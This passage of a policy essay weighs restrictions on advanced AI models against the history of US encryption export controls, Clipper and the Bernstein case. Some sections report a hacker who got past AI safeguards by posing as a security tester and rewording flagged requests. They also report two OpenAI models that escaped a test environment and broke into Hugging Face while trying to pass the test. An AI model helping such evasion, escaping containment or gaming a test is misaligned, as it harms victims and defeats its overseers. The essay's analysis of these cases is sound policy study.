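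Recent US policy partly fits this prediction. In November 2026 the government issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It was also considering making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, as Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). But officials liked the disclosure plan partly because it would avoid new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations had already warned against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Political resistance can evidently slow the escalation that Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

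Kapoor and Narayanan still accept some delay. They think testing models before release could give defenders more time, and restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. If the gain is only a few months, they consider it urgent to use those months to strengthen defences, such as by looking for flaws in the systems of schools and small government agencies. Toner would agree with most of that, but Kapoor and Narayanan worry more that the restrictions will keep growing and draw attention away from the defences.

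They admit that their own remedy, resilience, has a weakness. It requires many public bodies to pass laws, spend money and work together, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. If governments keep neglecting resilience, the choice may be between a restriction that only partly works and very little protection.

### Flaw-finding tools that both sides had

The best historical evidence for this view comes from software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds malformed input to another program and watches for crashes, which often reveal security flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone could download them. Defenders could often use them better than attackers because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Fuzzers became a standard part of defence without governments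 having to restrict them.

In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, once caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and patching more reliably. During the painful transition, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

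A fuzzer also leaves more work to the attacker than a model like Mythos Preview does. It reports a crash, but a skilled person still has to work out whether the crash is exploitable and build the exploit. Mythos Preview did both for the wolfSSL flaw. A shortage of skilled attackers probably limited the harm from fuzzers, so that shortage offers less protection now. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that restricting flaw-finding would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence stopped favouring defenders. That conclusion depends on evidence that could change with each new model.

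### Requests that look alike

Safeguards on a closed model have to separate attackers from defenders, but the text of a request often doesn't show which of them sent it. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a persuasive email, which could be for marketing or for fraud. Refusing all such requests would block a lot of honest work, but granting them all would help criminals.

Cybersecurity analyst Tom Uren reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that a young and fairly careless hacker in Addis Ababa used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker presented the work as an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request less aggressively and carried on.

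Safeguards on closed AI models can hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI-driven intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, but the safeguards blocked them because the log contained real attack commands. They then completed the analysis on their own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

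The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) soon reported that the intruders were two of OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment and were trying to find out how to pass the test. No criminal had evaded a restriction, so the incident is not the clear example it seems to be of rules that bind only the defender. It still shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders in an emergency and that an open-weight model can help them respond. Hugging Face wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures" and advised defenders to have a model ready to run before they need it.

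### Customers who go elsewhere

William Reinsch ran US export administration as an under secretary of commerce in the Clinton years. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the think tank CSIS, he says officials risk controlling either too little or too much. If they control too little, adversaries get military capabilities. If they control too much, American companies lose the revenue that pays for their next products, and foreign buyers turn to other suppliers, whose products may be worse but are better than nothing. Reinsch lists encryption, night-vision equipment and commercial satellites among the technologies where this happened.

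There is good evidence that some buyers of encryption switched to foreign suppliers. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. The paper cites Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, which entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. It later won half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the controls also cost American firms sales of other software.

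Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, helped fund the survey. A count of products also doesn't show how many people used them or that the controls created the foreign industry. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) repeated the count long after the controls had ended and found that two-thirds of the 619 suppliers were outside the United States. The company Brokat is better evidence because its initial advantage was the encryption that American firms could not export.

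The government's own study, by the Commerce Department and the NSA, was less alarming for American firms. According to the press release reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*, the study found in 1995 that American software still dominated world markets and that American and foreign export controls were slowing the growth of the encryption market. The NSA tested 28 foreign products and found some less secure than advertised. Customers couldn't tell, so they sometimes chose these products over American ones that looked weaker. That hurt American sellers but may not have hurt the NSA, which could perhaps still read the messages. Even in 2001, the Commerce Department maintained that encryption controls could be "very effective", because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography.

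Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that restrictions on AI are driving customers to China. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June 2026 order and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off. Japan's Sakana advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen, from China's Alibaba.

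The June order can't explain much of this. Graylin and Rosenwasser published their article nineteen days after it, so almost all of the rise on OpenRouter must have come earlier, and Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 that quickly. Low prices and the freedom to modify the models probably mattered more. Graylin and Rosenwasser also blame the older controls on chips, which they say pushed China to develop cheaper models and give them away. That is plausible, but nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could have bought all the chips they wanted. The order's effect would show up in later purchases by customers who now worry that Washington could cut them off.

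Reinsch thinks that supporters of strict controls wrongly assume American technology will always be the best, while those who want to sell it everywhere ignore how much will reach China and Russia. He sees no clearly right answer, but he compares the contest to a marathon in which a runner can either run faster or trip the other runner, and he prefers running faster. That may be good advice for a country competing with China, but a water utility has to withstand attacks that use whatever models the attackers can get, however far ahead the best American model is.

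### When attackers have the tools too

Uren considers the fight over restricting Mythos moot, because he thinks the Addis Ababa hacker could now do the same work with an open-weight model on a local computer. He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. His evidence is strongest for routine hacking. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5, released about two months after Opus 4.5, was competitive with it on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. A restriction could therefore still delay the discovery of new flaws, even if it does nothing to prevent routine break-ins.

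An obvious objection to open access is that publishing a model arms attackers the same day. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe explains that attackers who used closed models had to leave a record of their methods and targets with the developer, while those using GLM-5.2 can work unobserved on their own hardware. Saxe still opposes keeping the best models from defenders. He wants to get AI to them faster, even if attackers sometimes reach closed models too, and he objects to the June order because it shuts defenders out. More than 100 security experts raised the same objection in an open letter covered by SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

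Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that they narrow the gap by giving defenders the same class of tools that attackers can get. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert recalls that people also predicted great danger from open models when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. But GPT-2 could only write text, so that false alarm is weak evidence about a model that can build exploits.

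Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a middle position. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says their developers, like other AI companies, should reduce foreseeable risks. That duty would have to apply before a model is published to do much good.

A second problem is that many defenders won't use tools that are freely available to them. A small hospital may have neither the chips to run GLM-5.2 nor anyone who could act on its findings. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) cites a survey in which only 8% of respondents said they were ready to use AI security systems effectively. If that figure held for a thousand hospitals, an open release would let 80 improve their defences while the other 920 faced better-equipped attackers. The 80 might find flaws whose fixes protect everyone, but Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model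 Restrictions* finds, as Anthropic did, that people are finding flaws faster than they fix them.

Some hospitals may be unable to use a free model, which is a serious objection to open access. The same objection applies to a short delay, because those hospitals probably won't make much use of six months' warning unless somebody pays for staff to help them.

### Where the three views disagree

Toner favours a short delay, Hendrycks and colleagues want a long denial, and Kapoor and Narayanan favour open access. These positions depend on different answers to four questions.

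1. How long does a restriction hold? Kapoor and Narayanan expect a few months, and Toner expects any restriction to weaken as costs fall. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for much longer, if governments can control the chips and developers can protect the weights.
2. Whom does it slow? Supporters of denial have in mind terrorists with limited skills and criminals who use whatever is easiest. Their opponents point to the defenders who obey the rules and to attackers who can switch to a foreign model.
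3. Does anyone use the time? Toner's argument depends on it. For supporters of denial, a year without an attack is valuable even if nobody patches anything, while Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the restriction itself will become an excuse to neglect defences.
4. What damage outlasts the restriction, or the decision not to impose one? Published weights stay in circulation for good. But customers who leave may not come back, and weakened encryption can remain in use long after the rule that required it has gone.

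## How encryption was controlled and how it spread anyway

Strong encryption spread in several ways while US controls were in force. Researchers published the mathematics, a programmer gave away strong encryption software, and foreign companies wrote their own products. Meanwhile, most American software sold abroad still had weak encryption. The controls therefore held for different lengths of time for experts, corporate customers and people who used whatever software came with their computers.

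### Holding back the research

Until the 1970s, governments did almost all the serious work on encryption. In November 1976, "New Directions in Cryptography", by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, introduced public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. According to a formerly top-secret NSA history, the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public".

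One idea was to use the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which covered weapons, cryptographic equipment and technical information about that equipment. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer tried this before the agency had decided. He wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium, and warned that such papers could break the law. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* soon learned that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

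Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) describes how Hellman responded. He asked the university's lawyer, who thought publishing was legal but couldn't be sure a court would agree. The lawyer told him that if he lost, Stanford could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students were due to speak at the symposium at Cornell University on 10 October. A long prosecution would have been harder on a student than on a tenured professor, so Hellman presented their work while they stood on the stage with him. The government prosecuted nobody, and the letter did not delay the presentation.

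By then another method of public-key encryption was already circulating. *Scientific American* had described RSA, developed by three researchers at MIT, in August. The researchers offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it. The NSA had reviewed the grant application that funded this work but had not seen its importance. According to the agency's history, cryptologists doing classified work had found the same method five years earlier. Secrecy had therefore kept the method from the public for about five years, until outsiders discovered it independently.

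Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that July, first tried to get a new law. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could hold back sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years. People who disobeyed could be imprisoned for up to five years. Unlike the export controls, each restriction would have had an end date. But Congress and the White House wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade, and the bill did not become law.

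An existing law gave the government more power over patents. As Wallerstein recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied in October 1977 to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. About six months later, the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the invention secret or face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason and did not say how long the order would last.

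Bremer (1978), the foundation's patent lawyer, passed on a copy of the order in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*. Anyone bound by it had to warn people who already knew about the invention, but if they were foreigners, he had to say nothing to them and report their names to the Patent Office. Bremer explained that the usual way to fight such an order was to show that the material was already public. The foundation never had to try this, because the university's administrators apparently persuaded the government to withdraw the order. It ended in June 1978, after about two months and much bad publicity. A similar order against three Seattle engineers who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler lasted until October.

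Inman then tried persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a nine-member group of academics and university administrators that included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review of research papers and proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency could ask for changes or a delay. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could still ignore the result. Only Davida voted against the plan, partly because he feared it would become compulsory.

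Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA had handled about 46 papers under this system, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. The workload was manageable because a few dozen researchers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA worried more about missing a "blockbuster" than about the average paper. It also disliked reviewing a paper while a journal's referees were reading it.

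Accounts differ on how long the arrangement lasted. Inman recalled that it broke down after about a decade because cryptography had so many new uses, but the National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996. Either way, it can't have held back much. The council also saw no lasting chilling effect on academic research, although nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write because they were nervous.

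### Licensing software as a munition

In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) argue that the government soon realised it could control the products people used, even if it couldn't control research. It had no law against selling strong encryption at home and never seriously tried to get one. It relied on the export rules, which in the mid-1990s worked roughly as follows.

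1. A company checked which of two government lists covered its product. The State Department's Munitions List covered nearly everything that could keep data secret, including ordinary office software. The Commerce Department's list covered products that only checked passwords or detected tampering.
2. A company that thought its product belonged on the milder Commerce list could ask the State Department to transfer it there.
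3. If the State Department refused, the company applied for an export licence, stating the product, the foreign customer and the intended use. From 1983 a single licence could cover several customers.
4. The State Department decided whether to grant the licence. According to Altman and McGlone, in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, it relied almost entirely on the NSA's judgement of what needed a licence and what to approve.
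5. The company's contract had to bind the customer to the licence's conditions, such as a ban on reselling the product to another country. An exporter that made no reasonable effort to enforce the contract risked prosecution.

This procedure suited selling radios to a foreign army better than selling software through shops. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business customer would wait. Many manufacturers sold through dealers and did not know who the final customers were.

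A transfer to the Commerce list was valuable because the government then reviewed the product only once. The National Research Council set out the other main differences:

| | State Department (Munitions List) | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusing a licence | Broad, such as the national interest | Narrow, such as a high risk of diversion to a banned country |
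| Duty to consider whether foreign equivalents exist | No | Yes |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

The duty to consider foreign equivalents matters most for measuring delay, because refusing a licence doesn't delay a customer who can buy an equally good foreign product. State Department officials could take foreign equivalents into account but didn't have to, and a product that anyone could download abroad still needed a licence.

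The controls also covered programs that contained no encryption. The State Department and the NSA treated a program as a munition if it had a socket, a place where users could plug in their own encryption. The regulations didn't mention sockets, but software companies knew about the practice and rarely challenged it. Without this practice, an American company could have exported a program with a socket and let its foreign customers add a cipher from the internet.

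Out of caution, some software distributors removed more encryption than the rules probably required. Kerberos, a free system for checking users' identities on a network, used encryption mainly for that purpose, which the rules treated leniently. But it could also encrypt messages, so most of the sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code to stay out of trouble. One company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including features it could probably have exported easily.

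### The 40-bit arrangement

In 1992 the government agreed to a faster export route for mass-market software. Diffie and Landau describe a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a company founded on the MIT method. The National Research Council, using the NSA's list of changes, describes an agreement with the Software Publishers Association. The State Department would automatically transfer a program to the Commerce list if it used RSA Data Security's RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key.

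To keep users from strengthening the encryption afterwards, the program could not let them change the cipher or lengthen its key. If it contained both ciphers, it could not apply them both to the same data, presumably because encrypting something twice might make it harder to break. The public-key method that delivered the 40-bit key to the other person was limited to 512 bits, a higher limit because public-key ciphers need much longer keys.

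To check that a company had built the cipher as approved, the State Department sent the company test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its product and sent back the result. If the result matched the department's own, the product passed.

The council looked for an analysis behind the choice of 40 bits, found none, and concluded that the number was most likely a political compromise. Diffie and Landau estimated that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit message in about a month, which made 40 bits too weak to protect a company's product plans, let alone its personnel records. Volunteers with more machines later broke one in days.

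But the compromise could have hurt the NSA too. An interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message. If few people use encryption, the system can record every encrypted message as potentially interesting. But once even a few per cent of the world's messages are encrypted, there are too many to store, and the system can't sort them by content without first breaking each one. Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption could therefore have become a serious obstacle if enough people had used it. The NSA could accept 40-bit products more easily because so few people were encrypting anything.

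### Software on the internet and in print

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It combined several well-known ciphers and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, showing how easily strong encryption software could get around the licensing system.

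A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules. Prosecutors dropped the case in early 1996 without explanation. A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it couldn't have recalled the copies of PGP already distributed. The licensing system depended on having a company to fine or refuse permission, and there was none behind a free program on thousands of computers.

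Philip Karn, a network engineer at Qualcomm, tested a different weakness in the rules by asking the State Department about a cryptography textbook with complete programs printed in it. In 1994 officials ruled that anyone could export the book, but they then ruled that a diskette with the same programs was a "defense article" and needed a licence. Karn appealed, and his case was still in the courts two years later (Peterson, 1996, *Boosting cryptography's role in security*).

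The ruling made some practical sense, because a diskette is ready to use and a book is not. But the diskette only saves the work of typing in the code. Suppose a strong cipher fills ten printed pages, and a careful typist needs half an hour per page plus a day to find the mistakes. The licence requirement would then delay a foreign programmer by about two days. It would delay someone who can't program for much longer, because they would have to wait for somebody else to build the finished product.

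MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface designed to be easy for a computer to scan, which reduced the typing needed to reproduce it. Diffie and Landau suspect that this helped to end the Zimmermann investigation. That is impossible to confirm because the grand jury stayed silent, but the government never disputed that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the book. In 1997 PGP's developers deliberately used printed books to export the code of a new version. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and released a working international edition later that year.

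The government did not want a court to decide whether the same protection covered code on a disk or a website. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, and Peter Junger, a law professor, both sued to get a ruling.

### Products written outside the United States

American companies could also help foreigners sell strong encryption without exporting any. The National Research Council listed several methods that seemed to be legal. A company could sell a foreign partner the source code of a program without encryption, and the partner could add a cipher and resell the result. A foreign firm could also buy an American company, and the government generally did not try to recover the American company's encryption products. In February 1996 the press reported that RSA Data Security would fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software, which might be stronger than anything the company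 could easily export.

Foreign programmers did not need that much help, because the US government had published a good cipher. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked companies for a cipher to protect unclassified government data, and IBM's proposal became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. According to the NSA's history, the agency's staff disagreed over whether to help with the cipher. Some feared that a good public cipher would end up with drug traffickers, terrorists and Third World governments. Others had recently learned how much the Soviets were getting from the telephone calls of American officials and defence firms, and thought protection mattered more.

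The NSA decided to help strengthen DES against clever attacks, but it tried to limit the damage by pressing IBM for a 48-bit key. They settled on 56 bits, which made the search for a key 256 times as long as it would have been with 48. The agency also hoped that a single popular standard would drive out competitors and leave the NSA with fewer ciphers to worry about. By the early 1990s, DES was the most widely used cipher in the world, and foreigners used it widely despite restrictions on its export.

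Some foreign ciphers were stronger. Swiss researchers developed IDEA, which had a 128-bit key. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security, who wanted to be allowed to compete with a Japanese company, said it was selling chips with much stronger protection than DES by mid-1996. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe 1998), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, also cites the cipher GOST and strong public-key systems from New Zealand. These examples show that foreigners could design good ciphers, but not how many customers could buy a good product.

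Trusted Information Systems (TIS), an American security company, began trying to count encryption products in 1993 and regularly presented its figures to Congress and government agencies. By March 1996 it had found 1,181 products worldwide, including American ones. TIS had collected brochures and other printed material on the roughly 800 products in the version of the survey that the National Research Council examined, but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. By December 1997 the count had risen to 1,619, of which 656 came from 29 foreign countries.

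Hoffman and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the TIS survey, updated the foreign half in 1999. They posted requests on mailing lists and in newsgroups, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and found most of the new products by searching the web, which brought their total to 805. Germany's count had risen from 76 to 104 since December 1997, and Japan's from 6 to 18. Some of the increase may reflect how many more companies had websites by 1999. The most common cipher stronger than DES was Triple DES, which applies DES three times to each piece of data and was used in at least 123 foreign products.

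Such counts depend on what qualifies as a product. The NSA's history cites a March 1994 study that found 1,952 products in 33 countries, more than TIS found worldwide almost four years later, so the two counts can't have used the same definition. Counting products also gives a toy the same weight as a serious system for banks.

Quality is a bigger problem. When the council read the brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products, it found serious mistakes in how they handled keys. A British product accepted a key of one character. A Danish product used DES but took its key from eight typed characters. If the user typed eight letters, all in the same case, there were only 26⁸ possible keys, or about 209 billion. That is less than a fifth as many as a 40-bit key allows, so a customer who avoided the American export version could end up with weaker encryption.

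American products were not clearly better. One magazine reviewer, a competent programmer but not a cryptographer, got into the protected files of four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products similar in quality on average, and the council had no reason to think American security products were better. The surveys are therefore good evidence only that a careful customer could find strong encryption abroad.

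Customers also had to buy and install most of these products separately. Companies preferred to buy from large, established suppliers, and the large suppliers of word processors, browsers and operating systems were American.

### How long the controls held

The delay for foreign experts was close to zero. DES and RSA were both public by 1977, so from then on a competent programmer abroad could build strong encryption in the time it took to write the code. From 1991, the same programmer could download PGP. Attempts to restrain research did not delay the Cornell talk, and delayed Davida's invention by about two months. The near-zero estimate is firm because nobody disputes the publication dates it depends on. It also applies to the major powers, which wrote their own ciphers.

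Corporate customers waited longer if they wanted encryption inside a familiar American product. By February 1996, Netscape was selling a version of its browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and Canada. Rules that broadly allowed the export of such products took effect nearly four years later, in January 2000. Some customers got permission earlier, and others bought a foreign product, as the German banks did from Brokat. The longest delay for this kind of product was therefore about four years, and many customers who cared about security waited less.

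When TIS briefed the council in the mid-1990s, it had already found 450 standalone security products from foreign suppliers. The surveys do not record when each product first went on sale, so no one can calculate an average delay, but it was probably short. The controls may even have brought some foreign products to market sooner by keeping American competitors away.

The delay that mattered most to the NSA was in default encryption, which protects people who never think about it. Nobody can measure this delay, because it depends on what ordinary people would have used without the controls. The evidence about it is mixed.

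Browsers are the best evidence for a long delay. Netscape let people download a free copy, but foreigners could download it too, so it had only export-grade encryption. If the free copy had used 128-bit keys from early 1996, its users would have had strong protection on shopping sites that supported it about four years sooner, without doing anything. Microsoft likewise planned to ship a new version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit cipher. American customers could replace the cipher with a stronger one, but the council expected that many wouldn't.

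Email is the best evidence for a short delay. Anyone inside or outside the United States could get PGP free from 1991, but very few people used it. Stanford Magazine quotes Inman's later view of encryption outside governments: "You had a supply but no demand for it." He had expected far more foreign traffic to become unreadable than did. Diffie and Landau wrote in 2000 that only a tiny fraction of the world's communications was encrypted. They partly blamed the export controls, but also the cost of building encryption into a whole communication system, where it brings little benefit until nearly everyone has it.

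Few Americans used encryption either, but the export controls affected them too. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, so the rules influenced what they sold at home. Comparing Americans with people abroad therefore doesn't show how much difference the controls made. Low use in both places could mean that few people wanted encryption or that the controls limited its use in both.

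Diffie and Landau conclude that the controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of their fifty years. Diffie had opposed the government's policy since the 1970s, so he had little reason to overstate its success. But for most of those forty years, few people outside governments had computers that exchanged messages, so there was little for them to encrypt. The controls can only have meaningfully delayed default use once ordinary people were sending private information over the internet, which began in about 1995, at most five years before the rules changed. The delay could be close to five years for web browsing and close to zero for email.

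## What the delay was used for, and why the encryption controls ended

The export controls gave American eavesdroppers up to about five extra years of web traffic that was easy to decrypt. Intelligence agencies and police could have spent those years developing other ways to get information, and may have done some of that in secret. In public, the government spent much of the 1990s trying to persuade people to use strong encryption that it could still read.

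### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Matt Blaze, who was then a researcher at AT&T and later led the 1996 study of key lengths, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T recalled the DES version and sold the NSA version instead, for more than $1,000 each, and in return the government agreed to buy a large number of the NSA devices.

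The NSA's alternative was the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. It used a secret cipher called Skipjack, whose 80-bit keys had about 17 million times as many possible values as DES keys. Companies could export it freely because the government kept a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow.

1. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent key of its own. Two escrow agencies each held a share of that key, and neither share was any use alone.
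2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key. The chip encrypted the session key with its permanent key and added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum. It then encrypted all of this again with a "family key" that every chip shared.
3. The chip sent the resulting 128 bits, the Law Enforcement Access Field, ahead of the conversation. The chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid field.
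4. Police who had intercepted the call used the family key to read the serial number and took it to the two agencies. The two shares gave them the chip's permanent key, which unlocked the session key and then the call.

Vice President Al Gore liked the plan. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel at the time, remembers him saying that every other option required "very unsatisfying compromises". For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed Baker and ten others in 2021 about why the policy failed.

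The checksum was too short. The receiving chip didn't have the sending chip's permanent key, so it couldn't verify that the field contained the session key. It could only check that the checksum matched the call, and a made-up field passes a 16-bit check once in 65,536 attempts on average. In 1994 Blaze took an escrow card for computers, which the NSA had given him, and tried made-up fields until the card accepted one. Someone who sent such a field could use the NSA's cipher to talk to any other Clipper user, and police would be unable to recover the session key.

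The story made the front page of the *New York Times*. NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, replied that the system still met the government's "basic design objective" and pointed out that its use was voluntary. A criminal could avoid Clipper by using another cipher, so the flaw gave criminals little they didn't already have. As with export controls, the agencies were relying on most people to use the standard product, but hardly anyone bought Clipper.

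AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the Clipper chip. Encryption in software cost almost nothing by then, while Clipper required special hardware. Buyers also had to trust a cipher they couldn't examine and a database of keys that spies would want to steal. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed because of these problems even without the flaw. None of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought the flaw was decisive, and the government was still promoting a version of key escrow three years later.

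### What the 1996 committee recommended

Congress asked the National Research Council to study encryption policy. Thirteen of the sixteen members of the council's committee had security clearances, and many had worked in government, so opponents of the controls expected it to support the administration. But the committee concluded in May 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that it was inevitable in the long run. It thought export controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge.

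The committee wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES products easily, with the limit rising as computers got faster. It would have let approved foreign companies buy stronger products if they promised to hand over decrypted information on lawful request. It opposed any ban on encryption within the United States. It also advised the government to try key escrow on its own communications before promoting it to others, because nobody knew how to run such a system at large scale.

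The National Research Council thought that keeping some controls would give the national security authorities more time, reduce the short-term loss of intelligence, and let the government see the effects of one relaxation before making another. It valued delay only if combined with preparation. It wanted the government to give high priority to alternatives to traditional interception before 56-bit products came into wide use, and it supported a technical centre to help police with encrypted evidence. It thought such new capabilities would almost certainly help the agencies more than pushing key escrow on unwilling customers.

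The committee also expected the agencies to have time to prepare even if the government abolished the controls the next day, because companies would still have to decide what to build and people would take even longer to adopt it. If most foreign traffic would have become unreadable in eight years without controls and in ten years with them, the controls would have added only two years. The committee didn't estimate these figures, but its reasoning implies that part of the agencies' preparation time came from slow adoption rather than from the controls.

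The committee also worried that the government's influence over the encryption foreigners used might not last long. The government had some influence because American companies dominated the world market. The export rules had barely changed since 1992, while software companies released new versions every several months to a year. If foreign suppliers took over, the NSA would know less about the products it had to break.

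Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* reported that the software industry welcomed the 56-bit proposal but not some of its conditions, such as having to tell the government how each product worked. The administration did not adopt the proposal as it stood.

### 56-bit exports in return for spare keys

In July 1996 the White House announced a revised plan under which trusted private companies would hold the spare keys. Officials now called it "key recovery" and, as one of them later recalled, marketed it to people who might lose their own keys. That made sense for stored files, but the National Research Council had already pointed out that people have little need for a spare key to a telephone call or an email in transit, where police most wanted one.

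In October, Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years, after a single government review, if they promised to develop key recovery. Each licence lasted six months, and a company that made no progress could lose it. After the two years, exports above 40 bits would need key recovery.

Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, and more than fifty eventually belonged. It is unclear how many meant to deliver it. Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security was a founding member, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

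President Clinton also moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996. Exporters had wanted this for years because Commerce's rules were generally milder. But Commerce handled encryption under special rules, which the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court described in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The normal exceptions for published software and for software already available abroad did not apply. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but there was no deadline if they referred it to the president. No judge could review the final decision. Many of the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the work, according to Diffie and Landau, and the Justice Department gained a role in the process.

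Key recovery also required foreign governments to cooperate, since few foreign customers would buy a product whose spare keys were available only to American police. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, declined to endorse the idea in May 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October. In September 1998, before Gore's two years were up, the US government made it easier to export 56-bit products. By then, public contests had shown that outsiders could break 56-bit keys, and customers wanted 128-bit keys.

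### Source code in court

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein learned that the rules restricted the export of ciphers but let anyone export a hash function, a program that turns data into a short fingerprint. He wrote Snuffle, less than four pages of code that turned a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English and the academic paper about it. In June 1995, after he had sued, the department dropped the requirement for the paper.

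A district court in San Francisco ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before publishing. The same judge struck down the Commerce Department's version of the rules in 1997, but the order did not take effect while the government appealed.

On 6 May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. The majority replied that speech doesn't lose its protection just because it also does something. It objected to the officials' "boundless discretion" and the lack of a firm deadline or review by a judge, which left room for a narrower licensing system with proper safeguards. It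 expressed no opinion on object code, the form in which most companies sold their software.

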